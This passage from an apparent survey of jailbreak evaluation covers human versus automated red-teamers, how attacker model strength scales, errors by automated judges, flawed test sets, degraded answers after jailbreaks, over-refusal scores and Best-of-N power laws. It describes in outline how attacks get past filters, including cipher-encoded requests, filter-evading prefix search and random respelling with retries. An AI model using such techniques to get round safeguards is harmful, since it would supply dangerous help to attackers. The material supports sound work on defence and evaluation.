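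For these reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published multi-turn rates. It recommends that testers report the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the safety system, and whether the conversation restarts between trials. They should also report whether one harmful reply is enough or the attacker must complete a harmful task.

### People and programs

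The best-known comparison of human and automated attackers is the 2024 study by Li and colleagues, most of whom worked at the data company Scale AI. They used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could use only a chat interface. If the first tester got a partial answer, a second started from scratch. Human reviewers and a model judge then checked the claimed successes. The automated side consisted of six attacks, and a request counted as achieved if any of them succeeded.

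| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

Human ingenuity doesn't explain the whole difference, because the people could hold long conversations and vary the model's randomness, while every automated attack had a single turn. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a like-for-like comparison, and note that people cost far more. The study does establish that these defences were much weaker against a plausible user than their published scores suggested.

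Nasr and colleagues later compared people with an automated search on 29 tasks, though these involved prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. On each task, at least one of the hundreds of contestants succeeded. The search succeeded on 69% of the tasks, using up to 800 queries per task. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The contestants therefore did far better than the search when pooled, but the best individual did only slightly better. Pooling also gave the contestants many independent starts, whereas the search had one.

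Automation has since become a serious substitute for expert labour. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports higher success rates for automated approaches on most of its challenges, although manual work sometimes did better on tasks that required creativity. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an attacking model that found failures in both systems within days, without a human expert. Opus 4.8 still resisted 89% of attempts from the family of attacks that worked best against it. Successful attacks usually took only a step or two.

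### Skill and the strength of the attacking model

An average over attackers can hide how unevenly skill is spread. In Uchibeke's data, the 140 forbidden payments under the policies with approved recipients came from 24 of 790 contest sessions, and a single session accounted for 67 of the payments. Excluding that session would have cut the measured rate by almost half.

An attacker's subject knowledge also matters. Li and colleagues' testers were experienced at jailbreaking but had no technical background in biosecurity. When they tried to recover biological knowledge that developers had attempted to remove from a model, they found half an hour too short, so the researchers lifted the time limit. The testers still succeeded less often than on the ordinary requests. Li and colleagues suspect that a specialist would have done better, so the testers' success rate may understate the risk from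 trained biologists.

A novice can now get some of this skill from a reasoning model. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models a written instruction to jailbreak nine other models, then let them hold ten-turn conversations on their own, covering 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 obtained a maximally harmful answer from at least one target on 90% of requests, and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target or mistakenly started defending against the jailbreak. Testing with Qwen3 alone would have made the same nine targets look much more robust than testing with DeepSeek-R1.

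Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied the attacker's strength more systematically, with over 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attackers' own refusal training, so that an attacker's reluctance would not look like incompetence. Each pair ran up to four kinds of attack on 50 HarmBench requests. Capability was the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target $t$, the capability gap is

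$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The median curve across the targets they used for forecasting gives an attack success rate $q$ of

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=1.73\,\delta-0.79.$$

An attacker would succeed about 31% of the time against an equally capable target. An attacker with a capability score of 62% would succeed about 8% of the time against a target with a score of 81%, and about 70% of the time if the scores were reversed. Panfilov and colleagues infer that human testers, whose capability they put at 89.8% on the same scale, will become less effective as models overtake them. But real attackers can upgrade too, as when a fraudster keeps the capability gap near zero by renting a new model whenever a bank upgrades its own.

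The curve also omits several factors. Four early Llama models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, probably because of heavier safety training. People reuse tricks from one goal to the next, which the four attacks did not do. Extra capability also helps only when the target's refusal is weak enough to overcome. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, a strong model, persuaded other models to write essays against the scientific consensus on several topics, but could not get them to deny the Holocaust within five turns.

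Researchers have not settled which abilities make a model a good attacker. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more strongly with scores in social-science subjects than with scores in science and engineering, which would fit the view that jailbreaking is a form of persuasion. For prompt injection, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that models better at exploiting software vulnerabilities are largely also better attackers. Both findings are correlations, and models that are strong in one area tend to be strong in others, so it is hard to isolate the abilities that matter.

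### Budgets, accounts and bans

Testers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, though money and working time are often more informative. Success also depends on how the attacker uses the queries. *GPT-Red* (2026) compares an attacker that only makes many attempts with one that can query the target and revise its attack. Both were more successful with more queries, but the attacker that could revise did better with the same number.

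In deployment, a failed attempt can also cost the attacker an account. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that each failure leads to a ban with probability $b$. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)b}.$$

With $p=1\%$ and $b=5\%$, this is about 17%. But a fraudster with ten accounts has about an 84% chance of succeeding with at least one. So the bank's protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open another account, which tests of the model alone wouldn't measure. Li and colleagues didn't penalize testers for making more queries, so their results don't show how the testers would have done under such a rule.

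### Strong attackers or realistic ones

Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. Nasr and colleagues make the same assumption and also give the attacker ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much trouble it causes attackers. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is not really secure.

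A system that withstands the best attacker with full knowledge also withstands everyone who knows less, but the reverse does not follow. This is one reason to assume that attackers have full knowledge. Another is that designs leak, users share what they learn, and an operator who relies on secrecy may not find out when the secret is gone.

Others object that researchers defend against attackers who don't exist. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a situation where they apply. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicised "real-world" attacks and lists common weaknesses, such as failing to meet a real attacker's goals or being demonstrations by academics with no malicious purpose.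 *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites the slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients", from researchers who had looked for an attacker who did and found none. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that intrusion detectors are not built for outsiders to query.

That last point does not apply to chatbots, which exist to answer outsiders. The point about gradients applies better, at least where the operator keeps the weights private. But Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers needed neither gradients nor an expert to run them, only an off-the-shelf model and a page of instructions. It is no longer far-fetched to assume a persistent, articulate attacker who will hold a ten-turn conversation about each of 70 requests.

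The two sides are largely answering different questions. The bank needs realistic attackers to estimate next year's fraud losses, with goals and budgets taken from its own incidents, and it will have to revise the estimate as criminals get better tools. To decide whether the chatbot should be able to move money at all, it needs to know what happens once somebody has worked out how the defences operate. One defence relevant to that decision is software that compares each recipient with an approved list before paying. Uchibeke, whose company sells such software, reports that money reached a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs with the models alone and in none of 69,297 with the check added. The software ignores the conversation, so a fraudster gains little from knowing how it works, though it would not stop a fraudulent payment to somebody on the list.

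## Deciding whether an attack has succeeded

A bank's ledger shows whether an attack sent money to a forbidden payee, but no comparable record shows whether a chatbot's reply would help someone commit fraud. A jailbreak test therefore has to rely on a judge's verdicts in place of the true success criterion, $s$ in the threat model.

A clear criterion is not necessarily a good one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule perfectly, but the resulting success rate would be useless. Many jailbreak studies count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. This criterion is closer to what operators care about, but it doesn't measure whether the reply helps the attacker.

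### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

Let $a$ be the true success rate, the share of goals the attacker really achieves. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A goal can therefore end up in the success column in two ways. With probability $a$ the attack worked, and the judge notices with probability TPR. With probability $1-a$ it failed, and the judge is fooled with probability FPR. For one attempt per goal, and error rates that are the same for every goal,

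$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}]=\text{TPR}\cdot a+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how the same judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, attackers achieve half their goals against each system, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The error rates below follow from their other figures.

| | System A | System B |
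|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more successful attacks on A and counts more failed attacks on B as successes. A larger test would narrow the confidence intervals, but both measured success rates would still be wrong and the 14-point gap between them would remain.

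False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. Suppose the true success rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly marks 5% of failures as successes. The expected measured rate is 5.85%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are false. If the developers then cut the true rate to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only to about 5.1%, so a tenfold improvement would be easy to miss.

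A tester who knows the two error rates can reverse the calculation:

$$a=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

To estimate the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), people have to check a separate sample of its verdicts for each target system and each kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies rarely do this. The correction also fails if the judge does no better than chance, because TPR and FPR are then equal. This makes the denominator zero, and the measured rate is the same whatever the true rate is.

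Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which an attack's success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. When ChatGPT judged the attack, the rates were 64% and 36%, so at least one judge must be very inaccurate for at least one model.

### What fools a judge

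The crudest judges search the reply for phrases of refusal and count everything else as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reply can contain no refusal and still be useless to the attacker. In one example, the model responds to a forbidden request with swearing and enthusiasm, then just repeats the request in fragments. Two existing automated judges scored this as a complete success. Souly and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic had reportedly succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. The published example, a reply cut short, appeared to be the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full replies they obtained were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

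Their alternative, StrongREJECT, asks a language model to score each reply on three points:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the ratings for specificity and convincingness are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a compliant reply that is neither specific nor convincing.

To check the judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the middle rating for each reply. The table shows how far each judge's average score was above the human average, and how well its ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse).

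| Judge | Average excess over human score | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| Judge from the PAIR attack | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The phrase search overstated success by almost half the scale, and it tended to rank less useful jailbreaks above more useful ones. The last two judges did far better, but their average excess can be small because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On replies that people had rated above zero, StrongREJECT's score was still off by 0.196 on average.

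A judge that does well on one collection of replies may do badly on another. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as compliance, but seldom made this mistake with other models. Some judges count invented, worthless instructions as harmful. Attacks that append gibberish may produce more such instructions and so appear more successful than they are. One judge flagged replies containing only the markers for an unknown word or the end of the text. Language models used as judges can also favour their own output.

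In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, measured success fell as replies grew longer, which may also be due to the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that harmful instructions don't usually become harmless when more text follows them.

Many automated attacks use a judge to pick their most promising attempt. If the same judge also gives the final score, its mistakes can inflate the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using a separate model to pick the attempt lowered the success rate only modestly. But that model and the judge were trained on similar data and probably shared many mistakes, so this is weak evidence that the problem is small.

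### Test requests that harm no one

If some of a test's requests are harmless, its results can mislead even when every reply is correctly classified as an answer or a refusal. Suppose 20 of 100 "harmful" requests are in fact harmless. A system that answers those 20 and refuses the rest gets an attack success rate of 20%, although it has done nothing wrong. In the formula, all 20 are false positives.

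The set of 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined seems to have this problem. Its creators had sent each request once, without a jailbreak, and recorded success rates of 31% to 52% depending on the model, and as high as 94% in some categories. Either these models were extraordinarily unsafe or many of the requests were not forbidden. The creators also concluded that jailbreaks worked especially well on "political activities", with success rates over 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. But only one in ten requests in this category clearly broke that policy. Many asked whether the model could do something, such as help to build an AI system for political lobbying, without asking it to do so. A model that answers yes has broken no rule, and may still refuse the actual request.

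Souly and colleagues found other faults in popular sets of test requests. One request asked whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" but listed no symptoms. Another was for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model has presumably never seen. No attack can achieve such goals, so including them lowers the measured success rate for every system, or raises it if the judge accepts invented answers. In AdvBench, a widely used set, 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions, which gives that goal about 5% of the total weight.

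For their own set, StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues kept 313 requests that the major companies' models all refused when asked plainly. Each also had to have an answer that someone with internet access could write within an hour. This makes replies easy to check, but the set is a poor test of whether models provide dangerous expertise that is hard to find. It may also be becoming less useful for distinguishing between models. *A Safety Report*, a 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and others, found that most of them did well on refusal tests such as StrongREJECT.

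### How good is the answer the attacker gets?

A jailbroken model may try to help and still give a bad answer. Souly and colleagues noticed that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make it less capable. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this loss exactly. They used questions with known answers and made the models treat them as forbidden, because weapon designs are hard to grade and few people are qualified to grade them.

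The researchers made models refuse questions in three ways. They instructed Llama models not to answer questions on biology or mathematics, or trained them to refuse such questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they created a set called EvilMath by rewording school maths problems to be about topics such as bombs and drugs, which triggered the model's own safeguards. To check that strange wording alone was not causing mistakes, they also wrote a version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

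If $B$ is the model's accuracy without the restriction, and $J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, then

$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{B-J}{B}.$$

$J$ excludes refusals, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the jailbreak gets an answer. In one EvilMath problem about drug shipments, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but gave a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20.

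The tax, meaning the share of its accuracy a model loses under attack, varied widely. With PAIR, which rewrites the request, Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 91% of its accuracy on school maths, falling from about 94% of problems solved to about 8%. The highest tax in any of the experiments was 92%. Showing the model many examples of compliance reduced its accuracy very little, but this attack often failed to get an answer at all. On EvilMath, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy.

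Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced the model's accuracy, so ranking attacks by success rate alone can be misleading. A jailbreak that gets answers 90% of the time but cuts accuracy to a fifth of its normal level gives the attacker 18% of the correct answers an unrestricted model would provide. One that gets answers only 30% of the time but doesn't reduce accuracy gives the attacker 30%.

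They also found that jailbreaks did not degrade the answers of larger Llama models any less than those of smaller ones. This suggested that developers might be able to rely on jailbreaks to worsen the answers of even very capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers of deployed systems, to a range of Claude models answering harmless multiple-choice science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

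Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as it could. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the jailbroken figure is an average over the jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 normally | Haiku 4.5 jailbroken | Opus 4.6 normally | Opus 4.6 jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
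| WMDP Bio (hazard-related biology) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (gene cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Guessing makes Haiku's losses look smaller than they are. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. Haiku lost 33% of its total accuracy on WMDP, but 47% of its accuracy above chance. Opus lost about 3% of its accuracy above chance.

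Much of the difference came from ciphers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the question in code, and the weaker models often failed to decode it, so they never got to the biology. Opus's score dropped a lot only on gene cloning, and even there it stayed above Haiku's score without a jailbreak. On every test in the table, an attacker would do better with a strong model that needs a jailbreak than with a weak one that complies without one.

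The two studies conflict less directly than their conclusions suggest. The largest drops in answer quality in the 2025 study came from attacks in which a language model rewrites the request and may distort the question. Zhu and colleagues used only fixed templates and codes, which leave the question intact for a model that can read it, so they did not test whether rewriting attacks still ruin the strongest models' answers.

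The average accuracy loss of 7.7% also understates the danger from the worst attackers. Most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current filters, so the accuracy lost by using them hardly matters in practice. The most important jailbreak was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that gets a question past the filter when placed before it. On 25 harmful biology requests, it evaded the filter 92–100% of the time across three models, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy on the science tests. With an elaborate cipher that evaded the filter 52–92% of the time, the loss was about a third.

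Longer tasks may still be harder for a jailbroken model. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. The ciphers were supposed to hide the whole process from a monitor, but the model kept lapsing into plain text, so the figure may not show what a better-prepared attacker would achieve. All the questions and tasks were stand-ins for dangerous ones, and all the models came from one company. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to rely on jailbreaks degrading its answers, unless they have tested that model, attack and task.

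### Systems that refuse too much

Even a perfect judge would give full marks to a system that refuses everything, so testers also need to send harmless requests. The informative ones are close to the forbidden subject, since hardly any system refuses easy requests such as suggesting a recipe.

Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each attack with a harmless request on a similar topic. For example, it might pair a request for a plan to repeat a crime with a request for a historical account of that crime. Experts wrote the attacks, which are single messages about weapons, political violence, and criminal and financial offences. For each attack, they also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains particular useful information. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The risk score is the average percentage of yes answers, and the over-refusal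 score is the percentage of harmless requests that the system refuses.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

These results are from September 2025, and all five models are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score, but its margin of error overlaps with o3's, and it refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as o3 did. Claude 4 Opus did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures, so a lower risk score doesn't always come with more needless refusals.

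Because the risk score gives credit for partial answers, a score of 30 could mean that a model answered 30% of the requests completely or that it gave away about 30% of the useful information on every one. The first model is much worse if only a complete set of instructions is dangerous, but the second may be worse if attackers can fill the gaps from other sources. The three judges, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also appear in the ranking, so they may favor their own responses. The majority vote limits this bias, and the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro still received high risk scores of about 55 and 62.

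An operator choosing between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 has to decide how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one harmful answer. Taking the scores at face value, o3 scores 3.05 points worse on attacks but refuses 13.65 points fewer harmless requests. If one in a thousand requests on these subjects is malicious, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the better choice only if a harmful answer is at least 4,500 times as bad as a needless refusal. A harmful answer about weapons could be that bad, but one about petty fraud is unlikely to be.

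*Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines both sides of this trade-off in a single number. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched the index on December 1, 2026. It draws on five tests, including a version of Fortress, a test of over-refusal and the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight on the grounds that the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy for now, because the right response to them depends on judgement or context.

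When an index averages the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests with the rate at which it answers harmless ones, the type of mean determines how heavily the index penalizes blanket refusal. Suppose the refusal rate gets two-thirds of the weight. With an arithmetic mean, a model that refuses everything scores 67 out of 100, slightly more than the 66 scored by a model that refuses half of the harmful requests and answers 98% of the harmless ones. With a harmonic mean, the model that refuses everything scores zero, because a harmonic mean is zero whenever either rate is zero.

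Scores on the index also depend on whether the tested system includes safety filters. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, but runs openly available models without safety filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same. A company that adds its own filters to an open model may therefore have a more robust system than the model's score suggests, but the filters may also cause it to refuse more harmless requests.

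## Average success, repeated attempts and the worst case

Suppose an attacker tries the same 100 goals on two systems. Every attempt against system A has a 2% chance of success, whatever the goal. Against system B, attempts always succeed for two of the goals and always fail for the other 98. With one attempt per goal, the expected success rate is 2% against either system. After 100 attempts per goal, the attacker will have achieved about 87% of the goals against A, but only 2% against B. Yet B is much weaker than A against anyone who wants one of those two goals, because the first attempt always succeeds.

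All these figures come from the same attacker and judge. They differ only in how they combine the results of individual attempts, and published attack success rates use several such methods.

### Four ways of combining the same results

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a single attempt achieves goal $i$, and let $n$ be the number of goals. The one-shot success rate is the average

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i.$$

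For success within $K$ attempts, start with one goal. Each attempt fails with probability $1-p_i$. If the attempts are independent, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^K$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p_i)^K$. Averaging over the goals gives

$$S_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big].$$

For system A, $0.98^{100}$ is about 0.13, which leaves the 87%.

The rate on the worst goal is the largest $p_i$, which is 2% for A and 100% for B. Testers can also average $p_i$ within each category of goals, such as fraud or weapons, and report the highest of those averages.

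The rate under the best attack per goal requires several attacks. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that attack $j$ achieves goal $i$ in one attempt, the rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,p_{ij}.$$

Suppose one attack always works on half of the goals and another always works on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each goal succeeds 100% of the time. Testers often approximate the success rate of such an attacker by counting a goal as achieved if any attack in their set succeeds, as Li and colleagues did with their six automated attacks. That count also includes some lucky successes. Six attacks that each succeed 2% of the time on every goal would together achieve 11% of the goals, although an attacker who picked the best one for each goal would still succeed only 2% of the time.

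The rate that describes the worst user depends on what that user can choose. A fraudster who needs one particular transfer can choose only the attack, but someone who wants to embarrass the operator with any forbidden answer can also choose the goal, and will pick the easiest one to achieve.

### Why the average does not predict repeated attempts

Putting a published average into the formula for $K$ attempts can overstate the attacker's chance of success. For system B, the formula gives 87% after 100 attempts, but the true figure is 2%, because the attacker achieves each goal either on the first attempt or never, so extra attempts make no difference.

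In general, $1-(1-p)^K$ rises steeply when $p$ is small and then flattens out. The average of such a curve over unequal goals is lower than its value at the average goal, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Together with the fact that extra attempts cannot hurt, this gives

$$\bar p\ \le\ S_K\ \le\ 1-(1-\bar p)^K.$$

System B is at the lower limit and system A is at the upper limit. A system where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.04 for half of the goals, and never for the rest, also has an average success rate of 2%. After 100 attempts at each goal, an attacker has achieved about 49% of the goals.

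These limits are far apart for the newest models. Gray Swan, the company that makes Cygnet, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. The table shows three results from November 2026, with the limits that the inequality sets for 100 independent attempts per goal.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 100 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 100 attempts |
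|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 1.4–76% | 2.9% | 2.9–95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 2.3–90% | 3.3% | 3.3–97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 5.7–99.7% | 6.2% | 6.2–99.8% |

Astra is the most robust of the three models against someone who tries once, but it could be the least robust against someone who tries 100 times. This would happen if its failures are spread evenly over the goals and the other models' failures are concentrated on a few goals.

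The same arithmetic applies to people. Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants alongside its newest public contest, held in November 2026. They made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. If everyone had made that many, with a 2.8% chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 did, or 26%. Some participants presumably gave up early, and some were much better than others.

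The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. It overestimates the attacker's overall chance of success if the operator bans accounts after a failed attempt, and underestimates it if the attacker learns from each refusal.

### Comparing one attempt with 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers sometimes compare attacks using different rules for combining attempts. For example, Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of goals against a Llama 2 model, while GCG, the automated search for a string to append, succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It drew eight replies with each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per goal. A scoring model then selected the most promising reply, and the judge assessed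 that one. GCG searched for 500 steps but then drew only one reply per goal.

If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time. The comparison therefore cannot show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also use 392 replies for GCG, produced with strings from different steps of its search.

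They then reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests at each setting. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable, but the one-shot success rate stayed at about 20% at nearly all of them. Success within 49 attempts, however, rose with the temperature, the setting that makes the choice of words more random. At higher temperatures, many easy goals became harder, while others went from practically impossible to merely unlikely. The model became less like system B and more like system A, with almost no change in its average.

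Repeated sampling can also make an elaborate jailbreak look more useful than it is. In a comparison of 17 jailbreaks, each goal was tried about 50 times with a jailbreak but only once as a plain request. Against Llama 2 7B, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, they achieved 83% of the goals. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, and many requests in that set were not really harmful. Still, most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%, so anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

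### Best-of-N: how success grows with attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used repetition as an attack. Their program makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request before each attempt, and keeps trying until the model complies or the attempt limit is reached. They tried 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times each. If the automated judge had a false positive rate of 1% per attempt, it would record a false success on 63% of requests within 100 attempts, so they checked every reply it flagged.

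Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once. An attack that randomly changed the requests and retried them succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% within 100 attempts per request, which cost only $9, and on 89% within 10,000. These models are now old, but how success grew with the number of attempts is still useful for planning tests.

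At 500 attempts, the random changes made the attack between 3.5 and 22 times as successful as repeating the plain request, depending on the model. Repeating the plain request had worked much better in the Llama 2 experiment, which used an older model, a higher temperature and easier goals. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful altered requests again, the requests worked only about 20% of the time, so success within many attempts does not mean that the attacker has found a reliable jailbreak.

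They found that the success rate (ASR) after $N$ attempts roughly followed a power law,

$$-\ln(\text{ASR})=aN^{-b}.$$

A curve through the two Claude figures has $b\approx0.28$, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the left-hand side by about 0.53. The curve gives success rates of 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000. If all the goals had been equally hard, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have meant more than 99% after 1,000.

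To test whether the law could predict the success rate of attacks with more attempts, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000 for text, or 7,200 for images and speech. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were good for models with low final attack success rates but consistently too low for models with high ones, and underestimating the risk is more dangerous for an operator than overestimating it.

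#### Where the power law comes from

If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $K$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^K$, which shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern for individual goals in the Best-of-N data. The overall curve follows a slower power law because it averages over goals of very unequal difficulty.

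A simple case shows how. If the goals' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals that the attacker has not achieved after $K$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^K\,dp=\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

After 99 attempts, 1% of the goals remain, and getting down to 0.1% takes 999 attempts. The attacker achieves the easy goals quickly, so the remaining goals are increasingly hard. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if and only if the density of goals with success probability $p$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$ when $p$ is close to zero. A small $b$ means that many goals are almost impossible.

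This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the rise in the average.

A tester can therefore forecast from the spread of the individual $p_i$ instead of extending the average curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method cut the relative error in the estimated exponent by about a factor of ten. But a tester who sees no success in 1,000 attempts on some goal cannot tell whether the probability of success is one in 10,000 or zero. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack may eventually succeed on any request. If some goals are impossible, like 98 of system B's, the curve will instead level off, and the tester may not be able to predict this from the early data.

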